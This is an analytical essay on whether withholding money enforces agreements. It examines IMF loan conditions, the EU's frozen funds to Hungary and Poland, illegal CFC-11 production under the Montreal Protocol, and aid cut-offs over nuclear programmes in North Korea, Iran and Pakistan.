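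A shorter list of conditions is not always easier to meet, since the IMF could drop trivial conditions and keep the hard ones. Still, the finding fits a wider pattern described in *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a summary of research published by Boston University in 2026, which concludes that countries aligned with Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with less stringent conditions.

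American support may have secured Argentina's waivers, since the United States is the IMF's largest shareholder and was offering Argentina American money at the same time. One case isn't enough to establish this. Argentina was also running a budget surplus before interest payments, and the IMF might have excused any borrower that did so.

Lenders also relent because of how they budget. Aid agencies usually set aside a sum for each country in advance, as the development economist Jakob Svensson described in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003). Suppose an official has $50 million for a country whose government breaks its promises. Paying makes the year's work look complete, while withholding the money may leave it unspent and gains the official nothing. The government can see this, so it has little reason to take a threat to withhold the money seriously.

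Svensson proposed giving the official one budget for several countries and dividing it according to what each had achieved. Money withheld from one country could then go to a better performer, which would give the other recipients an interest in enforcement. But a country could lose money through no fault of its own if its neighbours did better or if it suffered a drought.

The argument fits aid agencies better than the IMF, which lends from a large pool and does not have to empty it each year. The IMF has a different reason to keep lending: it wants its earlier loans repaid. McIntire (2026), in *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro*, an open letter to the IMF's new chief economist, points out that Argentina, Egypt, Ecuador, Pakistan and Ukraine together owe more than 70 per cent of outstanding IMF credit. If the IMF cuts off one of these countries and the country defaults, the IMF suffers too. McIntire,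 a harsh critic of the institution, also thinks its staff have incentives to lend without enough scrutiny.

A lender would find it hard to stop lending even if it had no patrons to please and no old loans to protect. It makes the threat before the crisis gets worse but has to carry it out afterwards, when doing so may close banks and impoverish people who had no part in the breach. The borrower knows this. If it expects a waiver half the time, it will discount the threatened loss by about half, so a payment meant to deter a breach would have to be larger.

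### Can a loan buy reform?

Critics of conditionality argue that money cannot make a government carry out reforms it doesn't want. A reluctant government will do the minimum, collect the loan installment and reverse the policy later, while a government committed to the reforms, which the IMF calls "ownership", would have made them anyway, and the loan only makes that easier. On this view, the lender should focus on finding committed governments, because the threat to withhold payment adds little.

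The IMF's own work provides some support for this. The 2018 review found stronger ownership where programmes drew on a country's existing reform plans and where governments explained them well to the public. McIntire cites a 2002 study of long-term borrowers by the IMF's evaluators as evidence that countries stopped needing loans largely because of national policies and political commitment, and much less because of the programme's length or strictness.

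Nobody can observe a government's commitment directly. When completion rates fell, IMF staff took this as a sign of weaker ownership. That may be right, but if an incomplete programme is the evidence for weak ownership, weak ownership can't also explain why the programme was incomplete. Testing this would require a measure of commitment from before the loan, such as how the government's party had voted on similar reforms.

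Most governments include both willing and unwilling people, so a sharp division between willing and unwilling governments is also too simple. A finance minister may want to cut fuel subsidies while the energy minister and half the parliament oppose the cut. Losing a loan tranche can then give the finance minister more leverage without changing anyone's mind. Conditional money should work best in divided governments, and do little where everyone agrees or where the reformers are a small minority.

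Prior actions partly solve the problem, because the government has to show its commitment before it receives anything. The Special Initiative in Russia similarly held back most of its compensation until the factories had closed. But closing a factory for good is much harder to reverse than raising a fuel price, which a government can lower again once it has the money.

Those who think conditions still matter also argue that private investors may punish a borrower even when the IMF's own penalty is mild. Reinsberg and Stubbs report a study of monthly data from 30 emerging market economies, in which a permanent interruption raised the cost of government borrowing by about 3 per cent. Investors seem to treat the interruption as a sign that a government will not carry out reforms, so they ask for higher interest. For a government with an annual interest bill of $1 billion, a 3 per cent increase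 would eventually add about $30 million a year.

This cost is real but not crushing. Some of it might have arisen anyway, because programmes tend to collapse when an economy is already in trouble, which investors can see for themselves. Monthly data help to show the order of events but leave some doubt. The reaction of bondholders also matters less to a very poor country that borrows mostly from other governments and development banks.

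Market penalties have one advantage over official ones, because a friendly government in Washington or Paris cannot order investors to lend. It can only lend its own money, as the United States offered to do for Argentina. But Reinsberg and Stubbs also describe how higher borrowing costs leave the country more dependent on the IMF, so a government that failed to complete one programme soon needs another. The penalty then makes it harder for the country to finance itself, which is what the lender wanted in the first place.

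### Loans, crises and published accounts

An IMF loan is worth far less to the borrower than its face value, because the borrower has to pay it back. If the IMF charges 5 per cent and private lenders would charge 10, losing a $1 billion loan costs the government about $50 million a year in extra interest, whereas losing a $1 billion grant costs it the whole $1 billion. A loan is worth much more to a government that nobody else will lend to, because the alternative may be default. Most of the IMF's influence is over borrowers in or near that position.

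That influence should fade as the programme begins to succeed and the country recovers, because the government can do without the remaining tranches once investors return. In practice, countries often need the money for longer than the IMF's rules provide for. McIntire notes that nine of the fifteen long-term borrowers in 2012 had already been on the list in 2002, and that Pakistan went through seven arrangements between 1988 and 2001. Repeated borrowing gives the IMF more chances to withhold money, but it also leads borrowers to expect another programme after a failed one.

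A treaty that paid its members every year could withhold money in any year, not only during a crisis. But a solvent government that could borrow the same sum elsewhere would care less about losing the payments, so they would have to be larger relative to its budget to have the same influence.

The IMF can also find breaches more easily than many treaty bodies can. Central banks count their reserves, finance ministries publish budgets, and anyone can check whether a parliament has passed a law. The Board granted Argentina's second waiver knowing the size of the shortfall. In Senegal, by contrast, the IMF kept paying until officials found the hidden debt. The long freeze that followed suggests that the IMF may punish deception more severely than an openly missed target, although Senegal also borrows much less than Argentina and so could hurt the IMF less by defaulting.

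## What happened when the European Union withheld billions from its own members?

In 2022 the European Union (EU) froze more than €20 billion meant for Hungary, and it withheld even more from Poland. By comparison, the Multilateral Fund has $695 million for all its recipients from 2027 to 2029. The EU objected to political control of the courts in both countries and to corruption in Hungary's public contracts. Both governments passed some of the laws the EU wanted, but the EU released most of the money only after both had lost elections.

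### Three instruments and their voting rules

Article 7 of the EU's founding treaty lets members suspend the voting rights of a state that seriously breaches the EU's basic values, but all of them except the accused must first agree that the breach exists. Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other, so neither could be suspended. Money was easier to withhold because one friendly government could not block the decision.

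| Instrument | What the state must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionality regulation of 2020 | End rule-of-law breaches that endanger EU money | The Commission proposes and the Council votes by qualified majority |
| Conditions on regional funds | Respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights | The Commission alone |
| Milestones in post-pandemic recovery plans | Complete the reforms listed in its plan | The Council approves the plan by qualified majority, and the Commission authorises each payment |

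The Commission is the EU's executive, and the Council consists of ministers from the 27 governments. A qualified majority in the Council requires 15 governments that together represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, of which Hungary has about 2 per cent.

The conditionality regulation covers the widest range of money but is the hardest to invoke. The Commission has to show that a breach affects the EU budget, or seriously risks doing so, in a sufficiently direct way, and that no other procedure would protect the budget better. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (2022) explains why the alternatives fell short in Hungary. Audits mostly recover money after a government has spent it. The conditions on regional funds stop the EU from reimbursing a state's bills but not from paying advances. Recovery-plan milestones protect only the recovery money.

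### Hungary's seventeen promises

The Commission formally notified Hungary of its case on 27 April 2022, a few weeks after Prime Minister Viktor Orbán won a fourth consecutive term. The Commission had paid for a study of more than 270,000 public contracts from 2005 to 2021, which found that firms linked to the ruling party had become more likely to win them. The EU was therefore asking the government to give up a system that rewarded its allies.

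Hungary disputed the findings but offered 17 reforms, 13 of which included steps due by 19 November. The Council accepted many of them as complete. Hungary had built a public database of contract awards, started sending data to the Commission's fraud-detection software, and named an agency to help EU investigators when a company refused to cooperate.

Hungary was less cooperative on prosecutors. It created a procedure for challenging a prosecutor's decision to drop a corruption case, but the law did not specify what the prosecutor had to do if a judge overturned that decision. The Council decided that weaknesses like this undermined the whole package, however many smaller promises Hungary had kept.

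On 15 December 2022 the Council suspended 55 per cent of the money for three regional programmes in Hungary, about €6.3 billion. The Commission had proposed 65 per cent, or €7.5 billion, according to eucrim's *Council Adopted Historic Decision on Budget Protection vis-à-vis Hungary*. Hungary's partial reforms thus reduced the suspension by about €1.2 billion. The Council cited Hungary's cooperation as the reason, though Hungary had also just dropped its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax.

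The suspension targeted the government's budget, and Hungary still had to pay the towns and companies it had promised money to. The Council also barred new EU contracts with the public interest trusts that ran many Hungarian universities, because of weak rules on conflicts of interest. As a result, students at those universities, who had no say in the matter, lost access to the Erasmus+ exchange programme.

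On the same day, the Council approved Hungary's recovery plan, then worth €5.8 billion in grants. According to IEU Monitoring, the rules required the EU to commit 70 per cent of each country's grants by the end of the year, so Hungary could have permanently lost about €4 billion if the plan had been rejected. Approval preserved Hungary's claim to the money, but Hungary could not request a regular payment until it had met 27 "super-milestones" on corruption and the courts.

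### The release before the Ukraine summit

A third block of money depended on the regional-fund conditions. Hungary changed its laws on the judiciary in 2023, and on 13 December the Commission decided that Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence. Hungary could then claim about €10.2 billion as it submitted bills. The €6.3 billion that the Council had suspended stayed frozen.

EU leaders met the next day to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to veto. He left the room, and the other 26 agreed. Freund (2025), in *Hearing at the European Court of Justice begins*, asks whether the Commission had bought Orbán's approval. Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, helped start a lawsuit over the release, so he is not a neutral source. The timing is suspicious, but if there was a bargain, the EU got only part of what it wanted.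 Orbán blocked €50 billion in aid to Ukraine at the same summit and did not give way until February 2024.

The European Parliament asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to annul the release. In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who gives the judges independent advice, recommended annulling it. According to the Court's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she found that the Commission had released the money before some of the required laws were in force or applied, and had not explained why. She also found that it had not properly assessed the reforms to the Supreme Court and to appointments at the Constitutional Court. But she advised the judges to reject the claim that the Commission had misused its powers, because Parliament had not substantiated it. Her opinion supports the view that Hungary got the money too early, but doesn't establish that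 the Commission released it as part of a trade over Ukraine.

The opinion does not bind the judges. eucrim's page on the lawsuit, *Case C-225/24*, still listed no judgment in August 2026. If the Court annuls the release, the Commission will have to decide again, and it may be able to cite reforms passed since. A clawback would fall on the government that replaced Orbán's, much as the IMF's freeze in Senegal fell on the people who had exposed the hidden debt.

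### Money that disappeared

Under the 2020 regulation, a member state permanently loses suspended money that is not released by the end of the second year after the budget year it came from. Hungary lost about €1 billion this way at the end of 2024 and a similar amount at the end of 2025, which reduced the €6.3 billion suspended in 2022 to the €4.2 billion still available in 2026.

Each loss was about half a per cent of Hungary's annual output. The government had two years' warning of the first and three of the second, but still did not pass the remaining reforms. It was also putting up with a separate penalty for ignoring a ruling on asylum. In June 2024 the Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds.

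Orbán may have expected to recover some of the money through bargaining, or thought he could win another election without it. He may also have cared more about controlling prosecutors and contracts than about €1 billion a year for the national budget. The losses alone do not show which reason mattered most.

### Poland

The EU relied on recovery-plan milestones and the regional-fund conditions against Poland, and never used the 2020 regulation. The main dispute was over a Supreme Court chamber that could discipline judges and that the Court of Justice had found insufficiently independent. In 2021 the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping the chamber running. Poland did not pay, and the Commission deducted more than €500 million from its EU funds over time.

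Poland's nationalist government, led by the Law and Justice party, made concessions. It replaced the chamber with a new one in 2022, after which the EU approved its recovery plan. The withheld money gave moderates in the government an argument for concessions, but others could still block them. In early 2023 parliament passed a bill to unlock the money by moving judges' disciplinary cases to another court. A hardline coalition partner opposed it, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the government, sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal, where it stalled.

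Law and Justice won the most votes in Poland's October 2023 election but lost its majority. Donald Tusk, a former president of the European Council who had promised to unlock the funds, became prime minister that December. On 29 February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, of which about €60 billion was recovery money and the rest regional funds. More than half of the recovery money was loans. Poland received its first regular recovery payment, €6.3 billion, in April.

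Poland's courts had changed much less than its government by then. Tusk's justice minister had presented a reform plan and withdrawn some disciplinary cases against judges, but Duda was still president and could block new laws. That summer he sent a bill on judicial appointments to the Constitutional Tribunal.

The Commission had some reason to trust a government that had campaigned on restoring the courts' independence. But it released the money partly because of what that government intended to do, and the old governing party could argue that the EU had wanted a different government all along. The release would also be hard to reconcile with Ćapeta's later view that reforms must be in force and applied before the EU pays out regional funds.

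### Hungary after the 2026 election

Péter Magyar defeated Orbán by a landslide in April 2026, after campaigning on a promise to unlock the funds. The recovery money was the most urgent, because Hungary would lose the funding for any milestone it had not met by 31 August. By July Hungary had not earned any regular payments from its original plan of about €10.4 billion, which Bonini (2026) attributes to its inability to carry out the plan.

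On 29 May Magyar agreed on a €16.4 billion package with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Zsiros (2026) reported in *Hungary unlocks €16.4bn in EU funds after Magyar secures deal with Brussels* that Hungary would strengthen its anti-corruption authority, phase out the public interest trusts and join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. The package equalled about 13 per cent of Hungary's annual budget, according to IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn* (2026).

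| Money in the May deal | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| €10 billion, recovery plan | Commission found all but one condition met on 20 November |
| €4.2 billion, suspended under the 2020 regulation | EU ended the suspension on 13 October |
| €2.2 billion, other regional money | Covered by the May deal |

The Hungarian government announced on the day of the August deadline that it had met every milestone. The Commission disagreed about one of them, but the deduction should be "minimal", according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026). The recovery fund must make its last payments by 31 December 2026. About €3.5 billion of Hungary's €10 billion is loans, so the plan is worth less than €10 billion to the country.

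The suspension of regional money ended less than three months before another year's share would have lapsed at the end of December. Hungary notified the Commission of its reforms on 9 September, and the Commission moved to free the money two weeks later. Freund, who visited Budapest with two other members of the European Parliament to check the reforms, reports in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (2026) that the new laws largely met the conditions but that their effect in practice remained to be seen. The EU again released money based on very new laws, though this time Freund, who had criticised the 2023 release, broadly agreed.

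### The target's veto

No single member can block a decision to withhold money, but each can veto decisions on foreign policy, new members, taxation and the EU's seven-year budget. A state that loses money can therefore retaliate by blocking one of these decisions. Russia had no similar way to retaliate against the ozone treaty's members.

In November 2020, before the conditionality regulation was adopted, Hungary and Poland blocked the EU's seven-year budget and recovery fund. They relented after EU leaders promised that the Commission would not propose penalties under the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on its legality. The Court upheld the regulation in February 2022, too late for the EU to suspend any money before Hungary's election that April.

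A member's veto can weaken even a very large penalty. Suppose a government stands to lose €16 billion unless it reforms, and values the patronage and influence over the courts it would give up at €12 billion. It does better to reform. But if it expects to recover €10 billion of the money by holding up a vote on Ukraine, only €6 billion still depends on reform, and refusing becomes the better choice. Giving in once can also lead the government to demand more for its next vote, because it learns that obstruction works.

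Not every Hungarian veto was about frozen funds. In early 2026 Hungary blocked a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine for two months, apparently because of a dispute over the Druzhba oil pipeline. It lifted the veto in April, after Orbán's defeat, according to *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto* (Liboreiro, 2026). Hungary was still blocking the first stage of Ukraine's membership talks when Magyar made his deal in May, but he denied that the two were linked. Orbán's influence came from what he could obstruct, whereas IMF borrowers sometimes get lenient treatment because powerful members like them.

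### Did the money work, or did the voters?

The timing of Hungary's reforms suggests that the money mattered. Hungary had resisted the reforms for years, then passed them in about three months when €10 billion was due to expire. Its government worked from a list the EU had written, so the money influenced the content of the new laws as well as their timing. Even Orbán in Hungary and the Law and Justice party in Poland had made concessions that they probably would not have made without money at stake. The opposition leaders in both countries could also tell voters that a change of government would bring in billions.

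On the other reading, the money mostly rewarded governments that wanted to reform anyway. Magyar and Tusk had their own strong reasons to dismantle systems their opponents had built. Hungarian voters also had many reasons to be angry besides EU funds. Inflation had passed 25 per cent in early 2023, and the economy barely grew in the following years. Magyar rose to prominence in 2024 after a scandal over the pardon of a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse. Governments that received all their EU money also lost elections in these years.

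The freeze could also have helped Orbán by giving him someone to blame. Two months before the vote, The European Conservative's *EU Court Says Hungary Funds Were Unlawfully Released in 2023* reported accusations that Brussels was using money and the courts to pressure Hungary. Any such backlash was too small to win him the election.

The two readings overlap because the freeze may have worked by changing how people voted. Less EU money meant less public investment, which may have slowed growth and made the governments less popular. That effect can't be measured from two elections with so many other issues, because they don't show how Hungarians and Poles would have voted if the EU had paid the money.

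The evidence is clearer about the governments themselves. Orbán and Law and Justice gave up databases, procedures and a disciplinary chamber, but kept their wider influence over judges and prosecutors. Giving up that influence could have led to a leader losing office or being investigated, while the frozen billions belonged to the state. Freezing twice as much might have changed little unless the loss also threatened his hold on power.

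## Has withholding money stopped secret violations?

Hungary and Poland changed their courts in public, so the EU knew what it was penalising. A state or firm that breaks a treaty in secret can keep benefiting until someone finds out. The Montreal Protocol faced this problem in 2018, when scientists reported that someone was probably making CFC-11 again, eight years after all production should have stopped. They traced much of the new gas to eastern China, where the Multilateral Fund had paid to close the CFC factories. Emissions fell within about a year, apparently without the Fund taking any money back. Governments have also cut off benefits over secret nuclear work, with worse results.

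### How scientists found the CFC-11

Two networks, one American and one international, measure CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. The gas lasts about 50 years on average before it breaks down. Scientists know roughly how much disappears each year, so they can estimate how much is being emitted from how fast the concentration falls.

The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by 0.8 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012 but by only 0.5 per cent a year from 2014 to 2018, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). The atmosphere held a little over 5 million tonnes of the gas, so the difference of 0.3 percentage points amounts to about 15,000 tonnes a year. The first published estimate, in *Nature* in May 2018, found a similar increase. Emissions averaged 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000)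 more than in 2002–2012. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north.

Some emissions were normal, because old refrigerators and insulating foam still hold CFC-11 and slowly leak it. Chipperfield and colleagues concluded that new production was much more likely to explain the rise than faster leaks from these "banks". Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had also risen in eastern China, from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017.

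To find the source, scientists used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which record a spike when the wind carries polluted air past them. They then ran weather models to trace where that air had come from, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

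That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The scientists found no significant increase anywhere else they could measure, but much of the world has no station close enough to detect one, so the source of the rest is unknown.

The Environmental Investigation Agency obtained evidence from 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces that were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, according to its *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*. Executives told the agency's investigators that the practice was common throughout the industry.

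The campaigners also suggested a motive, which Yang (2024) describes in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and in 2013 began phasing out HCFC-141b, the legal chemical that many foam makers used. HCFC prices rose, and some firms secretly went back to CFC-11. If this explanation is right, the treaty's limit on HCFC-141b made it profitable to break the ban on CFC-11.

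Global CFC-11 emissions fell quickly after the discovery, by about 18,000 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2019. Park and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* that eastern China's emissions had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes a year, their level before 2013. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute about 60 per cent of the global fall to eastern China. The margins of error are wide, but unidentified producers elsewhere may also have stopped once they knew scientists were looking.

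By then the violation had added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes to the atmosphere. Because the extra emissions lasted only a few years, they delay the ozone layer's recovery by a modest 0.4 to 1.3 years globally. Foam still traps much of the gas, so more will leak out later. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) cites an estimate that the episode added between 146,000 and 1.32 million tonnes to the gas stored in foam.

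### What the Fund had paid, and what it could take back

The World Bank's *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ* lists a $350 million commitment from the Protocol's funds for the Bank's main ozone programme in China. This included $150 million, agreed in 1999, for closing CFC plants, and the rest covered other chemicals. The World Bank (2014) credited the CFC closures with contributing directly to global compliance with the Protocol, but emissions had already begun to rise by then without anyone noticing.

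The Fund's normal penalty is to withhold or reduce the next tranche. That was little use here because the CFC programme had ended and no significant CFC tranche remained.

China was still receiving money to give up HCFCs, but its 2012 agreement with the Multilateral Fund set limits only on those chemicals. A foam maker that secretly replaced HCFC-141b with CFC-11 would have reduced China's HCFC consumption and so helped it meet the limits. The agreement's funding deductions applied to excess HCFCs, not to illegal CFC-11.

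The Fund was paying China an average of about $80 for each ODP kilogram of HCFCs it gave up. A deduction at that rate for 7,000 tonnes of CFC-11, a single year of extra emissions, would have cost China $560 million. The Fund had also committed up to $385 million to end China's HCFC production by 2030, according to IISD. If the $95 million grant of 2013 was the first part of this, about $290 million remained. The deduction for one year would have used up that money, which was meant for closing HCFC plants, and left China owing the Fund about $270 million.

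The Fund's response was much milder. Its Executive Committee discussed the emissions at length in 2019, welcomed China's plans for stricter enforcement, and suggested that China hire a non-governmental consultant to study which rules or market conditions had led to the illegal production. China promised to report its progress to two later meetings. UNEP's *Statement by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* describes these steps but mentions no deduction or demand for repayment. Yang concludes that China avoided both formal attribution and a penalty.

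The parties had been stricter in an earlier case, when China exceeded its limit for a group of less common CFCs. According to UNEP, they formally cautioned China under item B of their list of responses but recommended that its aid continue. Over CFC-11, they asked their expert panels for more information and requested an overview of how the Protocol and the Fund check that countries keep to their agreements, according to UNEP.

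At a meeting in July 2018, Japan said it might be difficult to keep supporting the Fund at its current level if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. A cut in funding would have hurt every recipient, including those that had complied. The threat may still have worried China, which had received more from the Fund than any other country.

### Why production fell without a penalty

China's delegates at first accused the Environmental Investigation Agency of making baseless claims and using illegal methods to collect evidence. But officials were already inspecting the companies the agency had named, and in November 2018 China told the other parties that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

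UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) describes three hidden factories that officials destroyed. One stood behind a seafood workshop in the north-eastern city of Dandong. The other two were in Henan province, one in a machinery firm's unused building and the other in a resin maker's idle workshop. Inspectors found about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at the two Henan sites and recorded none at Dandong.

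That is very little compared with 7,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year. A factory's stock on one day can be much smaller than its annual output, but three small plants are unlikely to account for all the gas. Other producers may have shut down before inspectors arrived.

Officials inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and fined six of them a total of only 1.4 million yuan, or about $200,000. Ten makers of another refrigerant set up a fund that offered informants up to 500,000 yuan, roughly twice the average fine. The government also sent inspectors to all 16 plants that made carbon tetrachloride as a by-product and required them to install meters. This made sense because 16 suppliers are much easier to watch than thousands of foam makers.

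The Chinese government had little to gain from the illegal production, which made money for small firms and embarrassed the government. No evidence has emerged that national officials ordered it. Once the emissions became public, the government had good reasons to stop them whatever happened to its grants. The remaining $290 million was trivial for an economy of China's size.

The CFC-11 case therefore gives some support to Chayes and Chayes's view that exposure alone could deter violations. But exposure worked through Chinese inspectors and police, who could punish the firms. Emissions rose in 2013 and nobody reported the problem publicly until 2018, so the foam makers had about five years of cheap material.

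A large automatic penalty might have made things worse, because losing money for every tonne its inspectors found would have given China a reason to find less. A fund that wants a government to search for hidden factories may have to treat violations the government finds and reports more leniently than those outsiders discover.

### The 2025 decision on monitoring

Scientists could find the CFC-11 without China's permission because the wind carried it to stations in South Korea and Japan. Few other industrial regions have suitable stations downwind. For HFC-23, another gas that factories emit, all the regional estimates together accounted for only about 43 per cent of global emissions in 2023, according to UNEP.

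Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that gaps between reported and measured emissions were one of the more contentious issues when the parties met in Nairobi in November 2025. A year earlier, the parties had approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new monitoring stations. According to UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), they added $100,000 for 2026 to continue the assessment and prepare for monitoring at sites where the countries concerned were willing. They also asked the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee to take the cost of stations into account when considering funding for pilot projects.

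If the Fund pays for stations, it could later use their evidence to withhold money. But participation is voluntary, and a government that is hiding violations can refuse to host a station. Its neighbours might agree to host one, and that is how evidence was found against producers in eastern China.

The parties have also started to share information about individual cases. According to UNEP, by 2026 they had submitted 31 cases of illegal production or consumption under a decision that followed the CFC-11 affair. The count includes only cases that governments found and chose to report, so it is a poor measure of how much illegal production there is. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) notes that the affair led to several official studies of weaknesses in the Protocol's institutions.

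### North Korea loses its fuel oil

In nuclear cases, the government itself usually runs the secret programme, so exposing it does not turn the government against the violators. Governments have also been much more willing to cut off benefits in these cases.

Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea stopped operating its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor the site. In return, an American-led consortium would build North Korea two power reactors and deliver 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. At 2002 prices of roughly $150 a tonne, the oil was worth about $75 million a year.

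In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly confronted officials in Pyongyang with intelligence that North Korea was secretly trying to enrich uranium, another way to make material for a bomb. Kelly's delegation said the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. American agencies had evidence of purchases for a programme but knew much less about how far it had advanced. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant, which supports the suspicion about its aims but does not show what existed in 2002.

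The consortium stopped the oil shipments in December 2002. Within weeks North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor, removed the IAEA's seals and cameras, and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from having nuclear weapons. It then extracted enough plutonium for several bombs from about 8,000 used fuel rods that the inspectors had been guarding, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

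North Korea had been receiving oil in exchange for freezing its plutonium program, and it was apparently keeping that part of the deal. Cutting off the oil over uranium enrichment gave it an excuse to end the freeze, and plutonium was the quicker way to build a bomb. Critics think the United States should have kept the freeze in place while negotiating over enrichment.

The argument for cutting off the oil was that continued deliveries would have rewarded cheating and shown other states that they could keep their benefits while working on a second programme. North Korea might have left the deal anyway. The promised reactors were years behind schedule, and President George W. Bush had called the country part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. The cut clearly failed to stop the secret work, but it is less certain that continued deliveries would have preserved the freeze for long.

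### Iran loses some technical help

The IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation. In March 2007 its board halted or restricted 22 of its 55 projects with Iran, after the United Nations Security Council had limited such help in December 2006.

An Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for about 18 years. By 2007 Iran was enriching uranium openly at Natanz, despite the Security Council's demand that it stop. The cut was a response to this open defiance.

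The US Government Accountability Office later counted about $55 million in IAEA technical help to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria combined from 1997 to 2007. Even if all of it had gone to Iran, that would have been about $5 million a year, while Iran's oil exports earned more than $50 billion in 2007. A cut this small could at most show disapproval or keep useful knowledge from the programme.

Iran went on installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had about 3,000 at Natanz by the end of 2007. Losing 22 projects evidently did not persuade it to give up secrecy. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building another enrichment site inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom.

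Much larger losses had more effect. American and European sanctions on Iran's oil and banks tightened sharply in 2012, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. It negotiated for other reasons as well, including the election of a new president in 2013, and it kept part of its enrichment programme. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019.

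A state has little reason to comply if it expects to lose the benefit anyway. Miller (2019), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues that relief must be prompt and meaningful once a state makes a deal. Businesses may stay away even after sanctions end, leaving a state that complied with much less than it expected, so Miller suggests that government export credits could help deliver the relief.

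### Pakistan loses American aid

The United States gave Pakistan much more than the IAEA gave Iran. A 1985 law, the Pressler Amendment, allowed most aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. President George H. W. Bush refused to certify this in October 1990, which stopped roughly $570 million a year in economic and military aid. This was about 1.4 per cent of Pakistan's national output, nearly three times the share Hungary lost each time a year's suspended EU funds lapsed.

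American officials had known about the programme for years. Pakistan had built a centrifuge plant at Kahuta using designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and its agents had been caught trying to buy special steel in the United States. In 1987 Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, said publicly that the country could build a bomb whenever it wished. But the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, so presidents kept signing the certificate until after the Soviet army left.

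The law also allowed Pakistan to do almost everything short of possessing a device, so most of the expensive and difficult work was over by the time the penalty applied. Giving up the bomb would not recover what Pakistan had already spent.

The aid cut may have slowed Pakistan's nuclear programme. In 1992 Pakistan's foreign secretary said that the country had the components for a bomb but had frozen production. Pakistan did not dismantle what it had, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, two weeks after India did. President Bill Clinton had offered Pakistan new aid if it did not test, along with the release of fighter jets it had already paid for. But the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, faced enormous public pressure to respond to India's tests, and no likely aid package could have removed the Indian threat.

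Pakistan kept its nuclear weapons and got its aid back. The United States lifted the main sanctions after the attacks of September 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

### When a cut ends the inspections

North Korea had let inspectors in under the same deal that supplied the oil. When the oil was stopped as a penalty for a secret programme, North Korea expelled the inspectors. The IAEA could then no longer see what was happening at Yongbyon, which made it easier for North Korea to run another secret programme.

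Iran reduced inspectors' access more gradually. It stopped applying the IAEA's broader inspection rules in February 2006, after the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. In March 2007, days after another round of UN sanctions, Iran said it would no longer give the IAEA early notice of new nuclear sites. Inspectors stayed at Natanz and the other declared sites, but a secret site like Fordow became harder to find. The loss of technical projects probably didn't cause this by itself, since Iran was reacting to much wider pressure.

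Pakistan had never let inspectors into Kahuta, so the 1990 cut did not reduce access there. But it did cause the United States to lose contacts within Pakistan's army, which controlled much of the nuclear programme. In the following years, Khan's network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

A fund could reduce this danger by paying separately for access. After a breach, it could withhold its main payment but continue a smaller one for as long as inspectors could work, so the state would still have something to lose by expelling them. The smaller payment would have to be worth more to the state than secrecy, which may be impossible for a government close to building a bomb. A fund also depends less on the state's permission when inspectors can gather evidence from outside the country, like the gas that reached Gosan.

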